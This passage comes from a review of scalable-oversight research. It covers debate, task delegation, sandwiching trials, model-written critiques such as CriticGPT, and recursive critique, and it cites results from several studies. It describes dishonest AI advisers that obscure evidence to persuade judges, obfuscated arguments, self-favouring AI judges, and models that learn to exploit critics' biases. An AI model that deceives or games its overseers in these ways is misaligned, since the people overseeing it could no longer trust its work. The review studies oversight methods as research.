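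Holland and colleagues suggest looking for errors that lean the same way over several rounds. This gives the judge more work and limits only the strategy they studied. They measure how much information the debate reveals, not whether it changes people's beliefs. Their result means that a correct verdict is not enough to make a debate safe, though it doesn't undermine the proofs that debate can lead to correct verdicts.

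### Delegation at every level

Wentworth makes a more general objection in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. Christiano has described an idealised form of task splitting in which a person hands questions to AIs, which hand smaller questions to other AIs, until the questions are small enough to answer directly. Wentworth strongly rejects this design. He thinks people delegate badly because they don't know what to ask for, and that the design repeats this problem at every level.

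For example, the official might ask about costs, passengers and disruption but not about flooding, and the assistant that handles costs might not ask about insurance. The official could then reach the wrong conclusion even if no assistant gives a wrong answer. If the questions at each level cover about 90% of what matters, four levels together cover only about 66%.

Christiano and colleagues compare task splitting to human organisations, which often do much better than individuals despite their problems. They think copies of an AI should be easier to organise than people, because the copies have no careers to protect and can work one after another. The copies also don't have to be efficient, as long as they help at all. These advantages don't solve the problem of questions that nobody thinks to ask, and even well-meaning copies could pass a mistaken answer upwards because it sounds urgent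 or convincing.

Debate is better at handling questions the judge fails to ask, because the critic has a reason to raise anything that would change the verdict. The official doesn't have to think of flooding if the critic does. Irving and colleagues consider this an advantage over ordinary amplification, since debate can work even when no person could find the right question.

The judge still has to understand why the critic's point matters. For flooding, the critic could show the official a map and the cost of repairs. A debate would probably help Wentworth less with his refrigerator, because the AIs might end up disagreeing about what he values, and he doubts he understands his own values well enough to say which AI is right.

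## What experiments with assisted judges have found

To find out whether help improves a judge's verdicts, researchers need tasks that the judge can't do but whose answers somebody else can check. A debate about which refrigerator is best for Wentworth wouldn't work, because nobody knows the right answer.

### Experts who only mark the result

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a test based on a 2021 proposal by Cotra. The test uses a model that is better at some task than one group of people, the non-experts, but worse than another, the experts. The non-experts work with the model until they think they have good answers. The experts give them no help, not even in writing, and only check the answers at the end. Cotra called this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

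For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound health advice from a language model. The model was trained on a lot of medical research and a lot of outdated or mistaken medical writing, and these people can't tell which is which. Doctors then check the advice.

The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system, except that someone can discover their mistakes. If a method of supervision fails, researchers can change it and try again. Bowman and colleagues hope to find methods that work on the first try for many kinds of tasks, so that people could eventually rely on them without experts.

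Nobody can directly test whether a method of assisting judges keeps working once the model is better than the best people, because no expert can mark the answers. Researchers have to assume that it does. That assumption is more reasonable if the method has already worked in several fields and for judges of very different ability. But experts and non-experts can share a misconception, and a test that checks non-experts' answers against experts' would count that as a success.

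In the first trial, Bowman and colleagues gave people 100 multiple-choice questions from specialist exams or 100 about short stories. The stories were about 5,000 words long, and readers had only five minutes for each question. Participants could ask a chat assistant anything.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
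| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90% | 94% |

For the stories, the "experts" were readers with no time limit. Help from the model closed a little over half the gap between unaided people and experts. Participants did better than the model partly by cross-examining it. They asked for individual facts before mentioning the question, or restarted the conversation and asked about each option separately to see whether the answers agreed. With the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

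The trial was easier than the full design in some ways. An answer key replaced the experts, and participants saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. The researchers also removed one person from each group who had scored far above the others without help (84% and 89%), because those two were not really non-experts.

The participants were also overconfident. On 84 of the exam questions, their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but was right only 81% of the time. Some accepted false claims from the model because the claims sounded plausible and they didn't know enough to object.

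### Critiques

A judge who doesn't know what to ask may do better with a list of possible faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find as many flaws as they could in short summaries of stories and articles. Some also saw eight criticisms written by a model. With this help, people found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer.

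People who had help from the model might have reported more flaws because they accepted whatever it suggested. To check, the researchers had writers produce misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of criticisms valid when people had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the others. However, most of the extra flaws were minor, and people with help still missed more than half of the planted ones.

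Saunders and colleagues also found signs that a model can recognise a flawed answer without being able to say what is wrong with it. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the gap between recognising flaws and explaining them did not clearly shrink. Such a model could warn a judge that an answer is flawed without identifying a specific flaw for the judge to check.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested critiques of code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT, then trained a model called CriticGPT to find them. Other contractors, who typically had five years' experience with the programming language, reviewed the same code. They spent about 50 minutes on each program but caught far fewer of the hidden bugs than CriticGPT. For mistakes ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred the AI critiques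 to human ones 63% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, then because they didn't know particular programming libraries, and only then because the bugs were difficult. Supporters of the second view worry about much the same limits of time and knowledge, and in this case an AI helper could make up for some of them.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's list wrote much more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms, which fits Christiano's claim that a flaw is easier to confirm than to find.

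In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported one, a second person read the critique and reviewed the answer. They lowered the rating substantially in 24% of these cases. Without critiques, a second person gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The comparison makes CriticGPT look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem, and the second person had read the critique before rating them.

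### Judging a critique instead of the work

People may find a critique hard to assess too. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judging a critique is easier than judging the work, and whether judging a critique of a critique is easier still.

The first experiment involved 32 graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some people answered a question directly. Others read two of those answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. A third person then read both answers and two critiques before answering. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% at the first stage to 83% at the second and 91% at the third.

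But the last person had the benefit of four other people's work, so the researchers calculated how accurate a vote would be with the same total effort. In mathematics, a vote among five people who answered the questions directly would be right 82% of the time, and a vote among critiques would be right 87% of the time. Judging critiques was 4 points more accurate than the vote among critiques in mathematics, and between 0 and 3 points more accurate on the other four sets. With 64 questions in a set, 4 points is fewer than three questions. The evidence that judging critiques is easier is therefore weak, although people usually worked faster at the later stages and felt at least as confident.

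People then judged AI models on questions that the models answered better than they did. The results for the larger of two models were:

| | Hard mathematics | English exam |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 44% | 34% |
| The AI's first answers | 63% | 66% |
| People reading two AI answers | 69% | 67% |
| People also reading AI critiques | 70% | 64% |
| People also reading critiques of those critiques | 66% | 72% |

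People who read two of the AI's answers did better than the AI, even though they were much worse than it at doing the task alone. Further levels of criticism helped in some cases and hurt in others, with no clear pattern.

AI models that judged their own critiques did badly, in most cases no better than with their first answers. When Qwen2.5 14B read one right answer and one wrong one, its critique reached the right answer 56% of the time, compared with about 1% when both were wrong. The model is small and now old, so these figures may not apply to the best models of late 2026.

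### Debates about stories

Most trials of debate use questions about short stories, usually science fiction. The debaters have read the story, but the judge has seen little or none of it and has to choose between two answers. This imitates the situation of a judge who can't take in all of the work, and since the story is fiction, the judge is unlikely to know the answer already.

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to each question about a story. Judges had 90 seconds to look at the story. They were more accurate when they saw quotations the writers had chosen, but adding the writers' arguments did not improve their accuracy further. The researchers suspected that the arguments didn't help because each writer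 had argued without answering the other side.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals to the arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges who saw the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

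Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, changed the set-up. Most of their debaters came from New York University's debate team, and the judge never saw the story, only short quotations that the software confirmed were genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. If $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer, and $t$ is the number of times they asked for another round, the judge's score was

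$$\log_2 p - 0.05t$$

Another round was therefore worthwhile only if the judge expected to learn at least 0.05 bits of information from it. This gave judges, like busy supervisors, a reason to save time.

For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time with a debate and 74% with an adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate no longer had an advantage.

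The benefit of debate returned with better AI debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used a model to pick the one most likely to persuade a judge. They tested both human and AI judges.

| Judges | Who argued | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2023 | People | 74% | 84% |
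| People, 2023 | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| People, 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| AI, 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | 54% | 76% |

In the 2024 trial, human judges who had neither a debate nor an adviser to help them were right 60% of the time. AI judges without that help were right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI debaters and advisers were, this time with AI judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive advisers made them less accurate. Being more persuasive helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, probably because the story contains better evidence for the right answer. When an adviser argues for a wrong answer, there is no opponent to present that evidence.

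The mistakes in the 2023 trial fit this explanation. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation that a more skilful debater might have found. With human advisers, 52% of the mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the evidence, which a more skilful adviser would probably do better. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 showed no benefit from debate because it was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

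### Why the early and later results differ

Judges in the 2022 trials could search the story and had quotations from both sides even when they saw no arguments, so debate was compared with judges who already had that help. In the later trials, judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters or adviser quoted. Quotations had already helped in the first 2022 trial, so some of the later gain over judges with no help probably came from the quotations rather than the arguments.

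Quotations can't as easily explain the gain over a single adviser, because advisers could quote the story too. But the single adviser was wrong half the time, which Michael and colleagues chose as a worst case of training on human approval. They point out that a real assistant may be right more often. The 10-point advantage therefore shows that debate protects judges from a dishonest adviser, but debate might help much less when the adviser is mostly honest.

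The later judges also had longer exchanges. In the 2023 trial they could ask debaters to explain a doubtful point, and they saw the correct answer after each debate, which helped them improve. The 2022 judges couldn't ask for a better explanation. In the first trial, a quarter of the judges who answered a survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

Debate seems to help less when the judge isn't missing a text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of reasoning tasks and found limited benefits, according to Wen, Lou and colleagues. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes the same work more favourably, reporting that debate made judges more accurate than a single adviser did and that stronger debaters led to better verdicts. The two accounts are compatible, because debate can be better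 than a poor alternative without helping much.

### What AI helpers miss

An AI helper may have the same weaknesses as the system it is checking. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, studied this by damaging good answers to difficult requests. In one example, they removed a condition from a database command, so that it deleted all user accounts instead of only inactive ones. AI models then tried to repair the answers, either alone or with feedback from another model, which played the role of a user and pointed out the fault.

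The researchers then gave an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, pairs of repairs by a smaller model, with only one repair in each pair fixing the fault. Gemini chose the right repair 87.7% of the time on requests where it could also fix the fault without feedback. It was right only 72.2% of the time on requests where it had needed feedback, which is where a person most needed help. This was still much better than guessing, so a model can recognise a successful repair even when it couldn't fix the fault without feedback.

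The result on real conversations was more worrying. A stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was tested on cases where only the repair made with feedback had solved the user's problem. It preferred that repair in 34% of them when the larger of the two models had made the repairs. The judge could declare a tie, so 34% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. The figure is also uncertain because another AI decided which repairs had worked, and it often disagreed with human checkers on these conversations.

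AI judges may also favour their own work. An AI with this bias that helps a person judge could lead them to choose its work over better human work.

A helper can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues collected long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban, and had experts mark the errors. They asked models whether each solution was flawed and, if so, why. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling whether a solution was flawed, but clearly worse at identifying the flaw. A judge who relies on critiques needs the helper to identify the flaw, because otherwise the judge has nothing specific to check and must take the verdict on trust.

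AI helpers can be much better than an individual expert at finding errors and still miss many. The hardest cases were arguments about code that reached the correct verdict by faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them, and human experts in 26%. The experts often disagreed with one another, so some of the faults may have been open to interpretation. On medical questions, the best model identified 80% of the errors, compared with 34% for a single clinician.

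### Short texts, known answers and mild opponents

The stories in these trials took half an hour or less to read, and the programs were usually short. McAleese and colleagues did not test programs with several files or study bugs spread over many lines, such as the confusion between cents and dollars in the 200-module program. One or two quotations can often settle a dispute about a story, which makes it hard to make the kind of obfuscated argument that Barnes and Christiano found in physics, where neither debater could locate the mistake.

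Most of the debate judges also lacked information rather than understanding, and could have answered the questions themselves if given the story and enough time. An official who had read every page of a report on a new kind of reactor might still be unable to judge it. The exam questions that Bowman and colleagues used are closer to the official's situation, since more time would not have given participants the knowledge they lacked.

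All the questions in the debate trials had known answers, and the judge knew that one of the two options was right. On a hard task, most of a system's attempts may be wrong, which would make the answers accepted by an equally accurate judge much less likely to be right. For example, if only 1% of the answers are right, and a judge helped by debate accepts 88% of right answers and 12% of wrong ones, about 7% of the answers the judge accepts are right.

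The helpers also had little training in how to fool their judges. Saunders and colleagues trained their model to imitate human critiques, and CriticGPT learned mostly from contractors who knew where the hidden bug was. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by choosing among 16 arguments, which optimizes for persuasion far less than training a model on thousands of verdicts would. In experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, training a model on human approval made human judges less accurate, though those judges had no opposing debater to help them.

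One possible exception is a 2024 study by Arnesen, Rein and Michael that Recchia and colleagues cite. Going by its title, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, training debaters to win can help the judge in at least some cases.

The purpose of helping judges is to train better systems, but McAleese and colleagues did not test whether their help has that effect. Ideally, they would have trained one model on the verdicts of assisted judges and another on those of unassisted judges, then compared the code each wrote. This was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They warn that this assumption may be wrong, because critics can introduce consistent biases, which a model could learn to exploit during training.
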